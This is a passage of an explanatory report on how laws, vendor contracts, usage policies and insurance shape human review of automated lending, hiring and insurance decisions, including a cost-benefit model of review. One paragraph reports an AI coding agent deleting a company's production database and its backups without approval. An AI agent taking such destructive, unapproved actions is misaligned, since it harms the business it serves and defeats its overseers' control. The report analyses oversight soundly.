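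The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, deleted the amendment in their compromise text of February 2026, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had worried that the change would make automated decisions easier to justify whenever a contract was involved, and it urged governments not to reopen the question. A presidency note from June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists the GDPR changes still in the text, and none of them concerns Article 22.

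*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions no change to Article 22 either. Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Parliament could still revive the amendment. For now, Article 22 remains as the EU adopted it in 2016.

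### Britain, California and the Colorado Privacy Act

Britain went further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since 5 February 2026. A company may now make significant decisions by software alone on almost any lawful basis, including its ordinary business interests, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

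The Information Commissioner's Office still takes a strict view of what counts as meaningful human involvement, so many lenders will fall under these rules. But the rules are much less burdensome than they used to be. A British lender that has an employee review every refusal now mainly avoids some notices and appeals, a small benefit for 50 hours of work a day.

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decision-making technology, and companies already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise the company must give notice, explain the decision on request and let people opt out, though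 it can avoid most opt-outs by offering an appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

These rules affect lenders less than they appear to, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers. The exemption applies to most of a typical loan file.

The Colorado Privacy Act, which is separate from the state's new law on automated decisions, gives companies a reason to have people review decisions thoroughly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that consumers can opt out of profiling for decisions about things like housing and insurance. A company must honour the request if the processing is "solely automated" or merely "human reviewed", but may refuse if it is "human involved", which under the state's rules means that a person actually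 considers the data or the output and can change the outcome. Most lenders are exempt from this act too, so the incentive is stronger for a landlord than for a bank.

### The EU AI Act and the power to intervene

The AI Act treats software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many systems used in hiring and in pricing life and health insurance. Article 14 requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

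The supervisor must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it is malfunctioning and interpret its output correctly. The supervisor must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and must be able to disregard or reverse an output in a particular case and to stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. If the lender has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and suspend its use.

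Neither article requires a person to approve each loan refusal. By contrast, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it. For credit, a trained analyst who watches the results and can overrule or halt the software may be enough, which fits Baum and Laux's reading of the article. But the lender can't avoid the duties by adding a reviewer, because a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even when a person signs the refusal.

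These duties don't yet apply, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products. A stand-alone system already on the market by the first date is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. This exemption encourages lenders to keep old models, because they could avoid Article 14 for years by doing so. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to those models.

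Vendors or deployers that breach the rules can face fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower of the two figures applies. Orrick notes that the 2026 changes extend tailored caps to firms with fewer than 750 employees and up to 150 million euros in turnover.

### Colorado and review on request

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The old law would have required companies to run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' impact. The new one drops those duties and gives rights to individuals, which in effect shifts the focus from overseeing systems to reviewing decisions.

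A lawsuit could still delay it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the original law in federal court and requested an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that, as of May, the state's attorney general could not enforce either version over violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling.

The law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, including a decision on a loan. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring the person or recommending a decision. A lender whose employee reads every file with the score on the screen is probably covered, just like one whose software decides alone. Software that only organises information for a person, without any score, ranking or recommendation, falls outside the law. A lender could remove the score to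 avoid the law, but it would lose much of the software's benefit.

The lender must tell applicants that it uses such software. If the outcome is adverse, the lender has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. An approval also counts as adverse if its terms are so much worse than those offered to similar applicants that they are likely to limit access to the loan. The lender in the example, which sends out approvals without further review, would therefore have to check its pricing too.

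After an adverse outcome, the applicant can have incorrect data corrected and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, must consider the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Checking payslips and bank statements will take longer than looking at a score. If each review takes thirty minutes, as long as assessing an application without software, 15 reviews a day will take 7.5 hours. That is three times the earlier estimate, but still much less than 50 hours.

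The statute doesn't define "commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that half an hour of an underwriter's time on a $300 loan isn't commercially reasonable, because the review would cost more than the loan would earn. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027, and those rules may matter more than the statute's wording.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, creates a similar right for consumer loans. A borrower can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. As in Colorado, a lender can't avoid this by having a person take part in the original decision.

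Colorado also limits how companies can shift liability by contract. If a lender's software discriminates unlawfully, a court divides fault between the vendor and the lender according to what each did. A clause that makes one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination is void, with an exception that protects vendors whose customers use the software in ways the vendors never intended. So a lender can't pay its vendor to take on liability for the lender's own careless supervision. The lender may still insure itself, and the statute doesn't affect most other contract terms between businesses.

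### The same refusal under each law

Suppose a lender's software refuses an ordinary consumer loan. The table compares what each law requires if the software decides alone with what it requires if an employee properly reviews every refusal before it goes out.

| Law | Software decides alone | Employee reviews every refusal | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Needs an exception; the applicant can usually demand human intervention | Normally no longer applies, unless the employee draws strongly on the score | May 2018 |
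| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and human review on request | No change | 20 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | A trained person must be able to override or stop the system; the applicant must be told about it | No change | 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention on request | These safeguards no longer apply | 5 February 2026 |
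| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction of data, human review if commercially reasonable | No change while the score affects the outcome | 1 January 2027 |
| California's automated decision rules | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or appeal, but not for data under federal financial privacy law | No longer apply | 1 January 2027 |
| State laws on medical cover | Nothing, since they cover only health insurance | Nothing | Varies |

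Having a person review every refusal changes the lender's legal position under only three of these laws, and the benefit is large only under Article 22. Laws that depend on how much the software influences a decision give the lender no reason to add a reviewer. If more legislators copy Colorado's test, case-by-case review may exempt companies from fewer obligations while costing as much as before.

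### From a company's fine to the board's agenda

The penalties in these laws fall mainly on companies. A breach of Article 22 can cost up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Colorado treats a violation as a deceptive trade practice, and its consumer protection act allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A lender that sent 300 refusals a day without the required explanation could in theory owe $6 million a day.

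Enforcement is likely to be much milder. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties, and until 2030 a company normally gets 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. At 40 euros an hour, the example lender would spend about 500,000 euros a year on reading its refusals, about as much as the Hamburg fine of 492,000 euros described earlier. A company that considered only the likely fine might reasonably decide against the reviewers.

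An order to stop can be much more expensive. European data protection authorities can ban a company from processing personal data in a particular way. If a ban stopped the lender from using its software, its staff would be back to 500 hours of work a day until the ban ended. The board would expect to hear about a risk to the whole business.

A notice of violation from Colorado's attorney general would also be a red flag, alerting a Delaware company's directors to the problem. If they have it fixed within the 60 days, the matter will usually end there. If they knowingly let the violations continue, the attorney general no longer has to offer time to fix them, and any penalty would be a loss that shareholders could sue over.

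Under the EU's AI Act, a bank can meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Those rules already make the bank's board responsible for how it controls risk.

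## Contract and insurance terms on responsibility for automated decisions

A company that has to pay for a wrongful automated decision may try to recover the money from the software vendor or an insurer. Whether it succeeds depends largely on standard terms that many customers accept as written. Some of these terms require human review where few statutes do. Others leave so much of the loss with the company that it may want human reviewers even when the terms don't require them.

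### Who answers to the customer

A company that uses an automated system is normally liable to the people the system affects, such as applicants or policyholders. Its contract with the vendor can't change that, because those people never signed it. The contract only determines whether the company or the vendor must reimburse the other afterwards.

In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including its chatbot's answers. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued their ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out requests after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents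 or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia and its rulings don't bind other courts, but its reasoning was conventional. Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It could have met that standard by correcting the chatbot, without having anyone read each answer. Human involvement didn't help much either, as Moffatt had also phoned an Air Canada employee on the day of the first booking, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against late applications.

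American regulators take the same view of software bought from other companies. Meson cites a July 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts attorney general and a student loan company whose underwriting models had produced worse results for applicants of some races and immigration statuses. The lender was liable for its models' results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, expects lenders to give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even if another company built the model.

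The software vendor may be liable in addition to the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him, one less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the federal district court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since federal discrimination law also covers agents. The court also noted that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else.

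In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case, Rita Lin, conditionally certified the age claims, which allowed other applicants to join (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 she held that job applicants can sue over screening that has a worse effect on older people, according to HR Dive. In June she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the group in the age claims and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated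 against anyone.

In the filings that Bot Mutiny describes, Workday argues that it only supplies software and that each employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. It adds that applicants report the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. A vendor has a better defence if it can point to a recruiter responsible for each rejection than if its software rejected people alone, but that defence is weaker if the recruiters never looked at applicants the software ranked low. Vendors therefore have a reason to want customers to keep people involved in these decisions, and they can easily ask for this in their standard terms.

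### Responsibility for output

Suppliers of AI models usually disclaim responsibility for what the models produce. Under OpenAI's May 2025 *Services Agreement*, the customer is "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for checking that they are accurate and suitable. OpenAI promises that the service will match its documentation, but otherwise provides it "as is".

This clause doesn't require a human reviewer. A lender could evaluate the output by testing the model on 5,000 old applications before launch and sampling 100 decisions a week afterwards. But the lender pays for any mistake it misses, so any check that costs less than the mistakes it prevents saves the lender money.

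In its *Business terms* (2023), OpenAI told customers to evaluate output "including by utilizing human review". The corresponding clause in the 2025 agreement omits those words, so customers can choose how to evaluate output unless another term prescribes a method.

Olga Mack, who runs the contract-data company TermScout, argues in a column for Above the Law that clauses making a customer responsible for all outputs assume the customer can see and control what the system does. That was reasonable when the output was a document that someone read before sending it. But an AI agent may change a record or send a payment, and the vendor controls the model, its guardrails and its updates. Mack thinks responsibility should depend on both who controls the system and who can see what it does, so a customer that accepts responsibility for an agent's actions should at least get a record of what the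 agent did, what triggered it and whether a person approved it.

Her argument is about what contracts should contain, and between two businesses a court would normally enforce the clause as written. But she identifies a practical problem for supervision. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) warns that older technology contracts may give customers no right to see an agent's logs, or to suspend or override it while it is running. A deployer with such a contract may be responsible for the system's decisions and employ people to watch it, but those people may have to rely on the vendor to volunteer the information they need.

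### Usage policies that require human review

Suppliers' usage policies go further than their disclaimers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The ban covers decisions, transactions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The sensitive areas listed include credit, insurance, employment, housing, education and medicine. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* similarly prohibits users from letting the company's agent make automated decisions in sensitive fields without human involvement.

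According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, Anthropic's August 2025 revisions were similar to OpenAI's and emphasised human oversight in legal, medical, financial and insurance work.

For a lender that uses OpenAI's models to decide applications, this term may be stricter than any of the laws on lending in the previous section. Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, Colorado requires review only when an applicant asks for it, and the EU's AI Act requires someone who can step in. OpenAI's policy has no general exception for low-value loans or for customers who consent. It also isn't limited to refusals, and an approval looks like a material effect too, because it commits a borrower to years of repayments at a particular interest rate. The lender with 1,000 applications a day, which now spends 50 hours reviewing its 300 refusals, would need 167 hours to review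 every decision.

The policy doesn't define human review. The term most naturally means that somebody examines each action before it takes effect, but a lender might argue that sampling or a right of appeal is enough. The policy also lacks the standards for reviewers that Colorado's law sets, so an employee who clicks "confirm" every four seconds might comply with the policy but not the law.

The policy also applies only to companies that use OpenAI's services, so a bank that scores loans with its own statistical model isn't bound by it. Some lenders might use an OpenAI model only to summarise payslips, then apply a simple rule that compares income with debts. It isn't obvious that the language model has automated the decision in that case, even if an error in the summary would change the result.

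OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners, depending on the proposed use and its safeguards. A large bank might get one in return for strong monitoring, but a small lender that signs up online is probably less likely to.

Enforcement is uncertain because OpenAI monitors how customers use its services but can't easily see a reviewer's work, which takes place in the lender's own systems. OpenAI is most likely to learn of a breach after something has gone wrong. It may then suspend the customer's access, which could be worse than a fine for a company whose operations depend on the model.

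### Approval limits and checkpoints

A usage policy applies the same rule to every customer, but a negotiated contract can be more precise. For example, it can let an AI agent pay insurance claims up to $5,000 and require an employee's approval for larger ones.

The limit then determines how much staff time review takes. If an insurer gets 1,000 claims a day and spends ten minutes reviewing each of the 60 that exceed $5,000, the reviews take 10 hours. If a cautious lawyer lowers the limit to $1,000 and 400 claims exceed it, they take 67 hours. Much of the cost of this form of exception review therefore depends on a limit that the parties may have chosen with little evidence.

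Incidents tend to lower such limits. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, said publicly that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups without anyone's approval. PocketOS had to start again from a three-month-old backup and rebuild the rest from emails and calendars. *Agentic AI contracts*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, uses the case to recommend a list of prohibited actions, such as deleting data or changing audit logs. The firm also recommends that customers test, before acceptance, that the agent refuses high-risk commands unless a person approves them. A named employee, such as the head of information security, would also have to sign off in writing before the agent gets access to any new tool or database.

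These terms mostly govern what the agent can access, not its individual decisions. One sign-off may cover months of work, so it takes little staff time compared with reading files. The limits bind only the customer and the vendor. If an insurer's agent with a $5,000 limit promises a policyholder $20,000, the insurer may still have to honour the promise, especially if the policyholder could not have known about the limit. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the vendor.

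Other contracts require human review at set points in a business process. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) covers contracts with integrators, the consultants who build agents into a company's systems. It suggests that the scope of work should specify which decisions the agent may make and where a person must still review them. It also suggests that the contract should identify who can suspend the agent or require more review if it performs badly.

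The payment terms in the same contract can discourage human supervision. Mayer Brown gives the example of a bonus of $50 a month for each second the integrator cuts from a process's average time. If every case includes a ten-minute human review, removing it would save 600 seconds and earn the integrator $30,000 a month. The firm also lists how often an agent hands cases to people as a possible measure of its performance. An integrator rewarded for a low rate has a reason to design the agent to hand over few cases. A board that wants human reviewers should check whether it is paying its suppliers to reduce human review.

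### Indemnities and liability caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims, and a liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Together they largely determine how much of a loss the deployer can pass back to its vendor.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement indemnifies customers against claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property. This wouldn't help a lender sued over a discriminatory loan refusal, however carefully the lender had supervised the model. Apart from indemnities and a few other exceptions, the agreement caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

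The customer also indemnifies OpenAI, and the cap doesn't limit this obligation. If a third party sues OpenAI because the customer broke the agreement, the customer must cover OpenAI's losses. A lender that caused such a suit by skipping the required review could owe far more than its annual fee. The indemnity also covers claims related to any application the customer built on the model, even if the customer broke no rule. A lender with its own application would therefore still have this obligation if it reviewed decisions properly, although the review might prevent the claim. A customer that breaks the usage rules also loses its protection against liability for OpenAI's indirect losses.

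Some negotiated contracts link the vendor's liability directly to human review. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* deals with vendors that use AI to produce work for a client, such as a financial model. It proposes that the vendor should be liable for defects in the work, but not for a claim that results from the client's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard, such as human review before anyone acts on the work.

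### A $2 million mistake

Suppose a wrongful automated decision leads to a claim that costs $2 million. The deployer pays the vendor $200,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee. The vendor has also agreed to indemnify the deployer for claims caused by the software if the deployer documented human review of the decision. How much each company pays depends on whether that record exists and how the cap applies to the indemnity.

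| Vendor's indemnity | Review documented | No record of review |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the cap | Vendor pays $2 million | Deployer pays $2 million |
| Inside the $200,000 cap | Vendor pays $200,000, deployer $1.8 million | Deployer pays $2 million |
| Under a separate cap of five years' fees | Vendor pays $1 million, deployer $1 million | Deployer pays $2 million |
| None for wrongful decisions | Deployer pays $2 million | Deployer pays $2 million |

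If the deployer pays everything, it might still recover up to $200,000 by proving that the vendor broke another promise, such as one about the software's accuracy. A broad disclaimer in the contract may prevent that.

The last row is closest to standard terms like OpenAI's. The first is best for the deployer, but few vendors would want to risk $2 million on a customer who pays $200,000 a year. The third row has a separate, higher cap for certain kinds of loss, often called a "super cap", which Mayer Brown describes as a common compromise.

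The condition gives the deployer a strong reason to keep reviewers only if the indemnity is worth a lot. At $40 an hour, 50 hours of review a day costs about $500,000 a year. If the indemnity is outside the cap, the record saves the deployer $2 million each time a claim like this arises, so the review pays for itself with one such claim every four years. If the indemnity is inside the cap, the record saves only $200,000 per claim, so breaking even would take five such claims every two years, and a company with that many should probably replace the software.

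Under a low cap, the deployer bears at least $1.8 million of the loss whether or not it has a record of review, so it benefits from anything that prevents the mistake. Reviewers are one option, but better testing or a spending limit may prevent more mistakes for less money. An indemnity that depends on review instead gives the deployer a reason to keep the record even if the reviewer catches nothing.

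Whether the vendor must pay can depend on how the condition is worded. Under Morgan Lewis's version, the vendor avoids paying only if the claim results from the missing review, so the deployer could argue that a reviewer would have seen the same false data as the software and reached the same decision. If the contract instead makes documented review a condition of the indemnity, that argument may fail, and losing a log could cost the deployer $2 million. Careful deployers will therefore record who reviewed each decision, when, and what documents they had. Those records take time to make, and they can be used against the deployer if they show that the reviewer spent four seconds on each file.

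Agreeing to review a vendor's work can also work against the client. Under Morgan Lewis's general rule, the client is responsible for decisions based on that work if the parties had agreed that the client would review it further. Read literally, the rule applies even if the client reviewed the work and missed the error. The firm's more specific examples concern clients who skipped the review, which suggests a narrower meaning, but a vendor's lawyer would surely argue for the broader one. A client that wants an indemnity should have the contract state that a reviewer's honest mistake doesn't cancel it.

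Companies can't shift some losses to others. Colorado, for example, limits the shifting of liability for discrimination. In other places, an indemnity may not cover a regulator's fine because the law bars companies from passing it on.

### How bargaining is changing

Clifford Chance wrote in February 2026 that standard contracts usually leave the customer with the risk of an AI agent's actions, because indemnities are narrow, liability caps are tied to the fees, and lost profits and other indirect losses are excluded. The firm noted that many contracts also make the customer responsible for legal compliance, even though the supplier largely controls how the agent behaves. Where a customer can't negotiate better terms, the firm recommended relying instead on operational controls, including human review of material decisions.

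Later commentary describes some change in contract terms. In June, Mayer Brown proposed that the party with the right and practical ability to make a decision should bear more of the risk. For example, if a company insists on an AI supplier against its integrator's advice, the integrator will ask for relief when that supplier's model fails. Morgan Lewis applies a similar principle and reports that broad disclaimers remain common for standardised products but face growing pressure where AI performs consequential business functions. Sophisticated customers now ask for accuracy standards, testing and defined checkpoints for human oversight. In return, vendors want exclusions for bad data, misuse and unauthorised changes.

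Mayer Brown acknowledges that control is often hard to assign. A wrongful refusal might result from a combination of the lender's old data, an update to the underlying model and an instruction the integrator wrote. Lander & Rogers expects vendors to accept liability for specific duties instead, such as testing the agent periodically or keeping recent backups, much as they already do in cybersecurity. Vendors would then do some of the monitoring themselves, which could reduce the deployer's staff costs, although they would presumably charge for it.

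This commentary comes from law firms that sell advice on negotiating these contracts. It is a good guide to each side's arguments, but it doesn't measure how often either side wins. The firms' clients are mostly large companies, and a lender with 40 employees is unlikely to get a super cap from a major AI supplier. Clifford Chance accepts that negotiation may not be an option for off-the-shelf tools.

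Systematic evidence is scarce. In a market analysis that Meson attributes to the law firm Jones Walker, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee. In the example above, such a cap would reduce the vendor's share from $200,000 to less than $17,000. OpenAI's cap of twelve months' payments is much higher, so the 88% figure probably doesn't describe large suppliers very well. The analysis also doesn't show how many contracts require human review. Without that number, nobody can estimate how many reviewers companies employ because of a contract.

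### What insurers will cover

Insurance could cover the losses that contracts leave with the deployer, but insurers have become more cautious about AI. In 2025 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mainly cover bodily injury, damaged property and wrongs such as defamation. They rarely cover the financial loss from a refused loan, even without the exclusions, and a conventional credit-scoring model probably isn't generative AI. The exclusions therefore matter more for defamatory chatbot output than for most automated decisions.

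Exclusions in professional liability and directors' and officers' (D&O) policies matter more. Professional liability insurance covers claims that a company did its work badly, and D&O insurance covers claims against its directors and officers personally. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" exclusion for both. The exclusion removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI, including claims that the insured company's policies or training on AI were inadequate.

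Human review wouldn't restore cover under an exclusion this broad, because the company would still be using AI. An insurer that excludes AI completely has no reason to ask how well the company supervises it. The company bears the whole loss, so it has a reason to prevent mistakes, but it gets no premium discount for any particular way of preventing them.

An absolute AI exclusion could affect directors more seriously. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement of a shareholder suit against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. A Delaware company generally can't reimburse its directors for such a settlement, because the money is owed to the company. With such an exclusion, directors facing a similar suit over automated decisions might have to pay from their own assets. The exclusion wouldn't make the suit easier for shareholders to win, but a cautious director could reasonably insist on more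 visible supervision or a different insurer.

Other insurers have started to sell cover for AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that back a vendor's guarantee about its model's performance. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for legal claims caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each system before insuring it. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% at that assessment to 85%, the policy could pay for the resulting claims. It wouldn't necessarily cover a single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received, because a system with 95% accuracy is expected to make some errors.

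Policies like these depend on a measured error rate, not on whether a person approved each decision. They encourage monitoring, since someone has to notice when performance falls, but give the deployer little reason to pay for case-by-case review. An insurer might even prefer a well-tested system without reviewers to an untested one with them.

Answers on an insurance application can also give a company reason to keep humans supervising automated decisions. Meson reports that cyber insurers are adding questions about AI to their renewal forms, and that the answers can affect both price and cover. A company that answers wrongly can lose its policy. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack, because the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication throughout its systems. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy.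 A lender that tells its insurer that an employee reads every loan refusal could find itself in a similar position if the reviewers have since left, even if no term in the policy required them.

An insurer could also make review an explicit condition of cover, though the consequences of breaking that condition would vary by country. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer normally can't use a broken condition to avoid paying if the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that occurred. If a British lender had promised to review every rejected loan application and stopped doing so, its insurer might refuse to pay for a wrongful rejection that nobody had reviewed, but it would still have to pay for an unrelated data breach.

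## How liability changes the amount of supervision a firm chooses

Most of the laws, contracts and insurance policies described so far change what a mistake costs a company, which then decides how much checking of its software is worth paying for. Few set the number of people it must employ to do that checking.

### When review pays

Suppose a company is considering case-by-case review for one type of automated decision. Five quantities matter:

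- c is the cost of reviewing one decision, including the cost of the delay.
- p is the error rate, meaning the share of the software's decisions that are wrong.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches an error when there is one.
- L is the company's loss from an error that nobody catches, including compensation, fines and lost customers.
- s is the fall in the company's legal loss on a missed error because a person had reviewed the decision.

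Review pays when

c < p·d·L + p·(1 − d)·s

The product p·d·L is the value of the reviewer catching errors. The rest, p·(1 − d)·s, is the value of having had a reviewer when an error gets through, because the company then loses L − s instead of L.

Suppose the software gets 2% of decisions wrong and a reviewer catches half of those errors. An uncaught error costs the firm $5,000, but the legal protection from having a reviewer cuts that loss by $2,000 when the reviewer misses the error. Catching errors is then worth 2% × 50% × $5,000, or $50 per decision, and the legal protection is worth 2% × 50% × $2,000, or $20. If a review costs $60, perhaps $20 for half an hour of an employee's time and $40 for the delay, it is worth doing only because of the legal protection.

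The size of s depends on the law and the contract. It is large when a vendor has promised to cover losses only if the deployer documented its review. Under Colorado's new law it is probably close to zero, because adding a reviewer doesn't change the lender's duties. It could be negative if the company's records reveal a careless review.

Companies rarely know d. A common version of the test leaves it out, according to Kovrr's *Oversight ROI Depends on a Rate Nobody Measures* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells AI risk software. That version would value the review in the example at $100 before counting any legal protection, twice its actual value. Kovrr also points out that reviewers reject correct decisions. If the reviewer in the example overturned 5% of the correct ones, at $250 each, that would cost about $12 per decision, and review would cost more than it saves.

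Error rates differ between decisions, so a sensible company reviews only the riskier ones. With the other numbers unchanged, catching errors alone justifies review where the error rate is above 2.4%. The legal protection a reviewer provides lowers that threshold to about 1.7%. The law also raises L. If $3,000 of the $5,000 loss consists of claims and fines, a company that faced no legal risk would review only decisions with an error rate above 6%. The law therefore accounts for the company's spending on reviewing decisions with error rates between 1.7% and 6%. Most of that spending comes from liability for the error itself, and the rest from the protection a reviewer provides.

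### Protection that only moves the loss

The company in the example gains $10 from each review, but society may not. If the $2,000 that the company saves on a missed error falls on someone else, such as a customer who now loses in court or a vendor who now has to pay, the saving is not a gain to society. Each review then costs $60 and prevents $50 of harm, which wastes $10,000 a day at 1,000 decisions a day.

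This assumes that L covers all the harm, but often it doesn't, because many people who are wrongly refused a loan never find out or never complain. If the total harm from an error is $8,000, catching half of the errors is worth $80 per decision, so a $60 review is worthwhile. The legal protection then pushes the company towards the right choice, more or less by accident. Part of s may also be a real saving, for example if a reviewer's notes settle a dispute before lawyers get involved.

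A bigger problem is that the protection gives the company less reason to pay for good reviewers. Catching an error saves the company $5,000 without the protection but only $3,000 with it, because a missed error then costs less. Suppose the company could instead pay an employee $5 per decision to click "confirm" without reading anything. This employee catches no errors, but if the law gives the same protection, it covers every error and is worth $40 per decision. The company then gains $35 per decision from the useless review, compared with $10 from the careful one.

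Rules on the quality of review can correct this. Under the British regulator's test of meaningful involvement and Colorado's requirement that reviewers consider the primary evidence, a company gets no legal benefit from an employee who only clicks through. If s is zero for a perfunctory review, the company loses $5 on each one and does better with a careful reviewer.

The loss can also fall on the reviewer, who then becomes the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier. Elish (2019) introduced the term in *Moral Crumple Zones*, a study of well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. Elish found that people could misattribute responsibility to someone who had little control over what the system did.

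Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

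The case also suggests that a reviewer can absorb only part of a company's liability. Employers are usually liable for what their employees do at work, so a company can rarely pass the compensation bill to a reviewer on an ordinary salary. It can more easily pass on the blame, and sometimes the criminal charge. Reviewers who understood this would presumably ask for higher pay, which would raise c. They might also become worse at the job. Htin describes social workers who use risk scores and face blame whether they follow the score or override it. This gives them good reason to choose whichever answer is easier to defend afterwards, which will often be to agree with the software.

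### What a court would call careless

In a negligence case, the value of a reviewer depends on what the court thinks a careful company would have done. American judges often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss.

If the formula is applied correctly, the company in the example would not be negligent for having no reviewer, as long as its $5,000 loss is also the full harm, because a $60 review would have prevented only $50 of harm on average. But a court that forgot that reviewers miss half of the errors would compare $60 with $100 (2% of $5,000) and find the company negligent. A company that expects courts to make this mistake has a reason to keep the reviewer.

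Htin thinks courts are especially likely to judge AI failures with hindsight, inferring from an accident that somebody should have prevented it, because even the developers often can't explain why the system failed. There is also no obvious way to measure the burden of checking some systems. Htin argues that if a hospital buys software because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, the burden of having a doctor verify the result approaches infinity. In the break-even test, the doctor's time costs the usual amount but d is close to zero, so the hospital is paying almost entirely for legal protection.

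When courts make errors in judging negligence, people often take more precautions than are worthwhile. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Oytana and Obidzinski, 2025) mentions this as a standard result in the economics of law.

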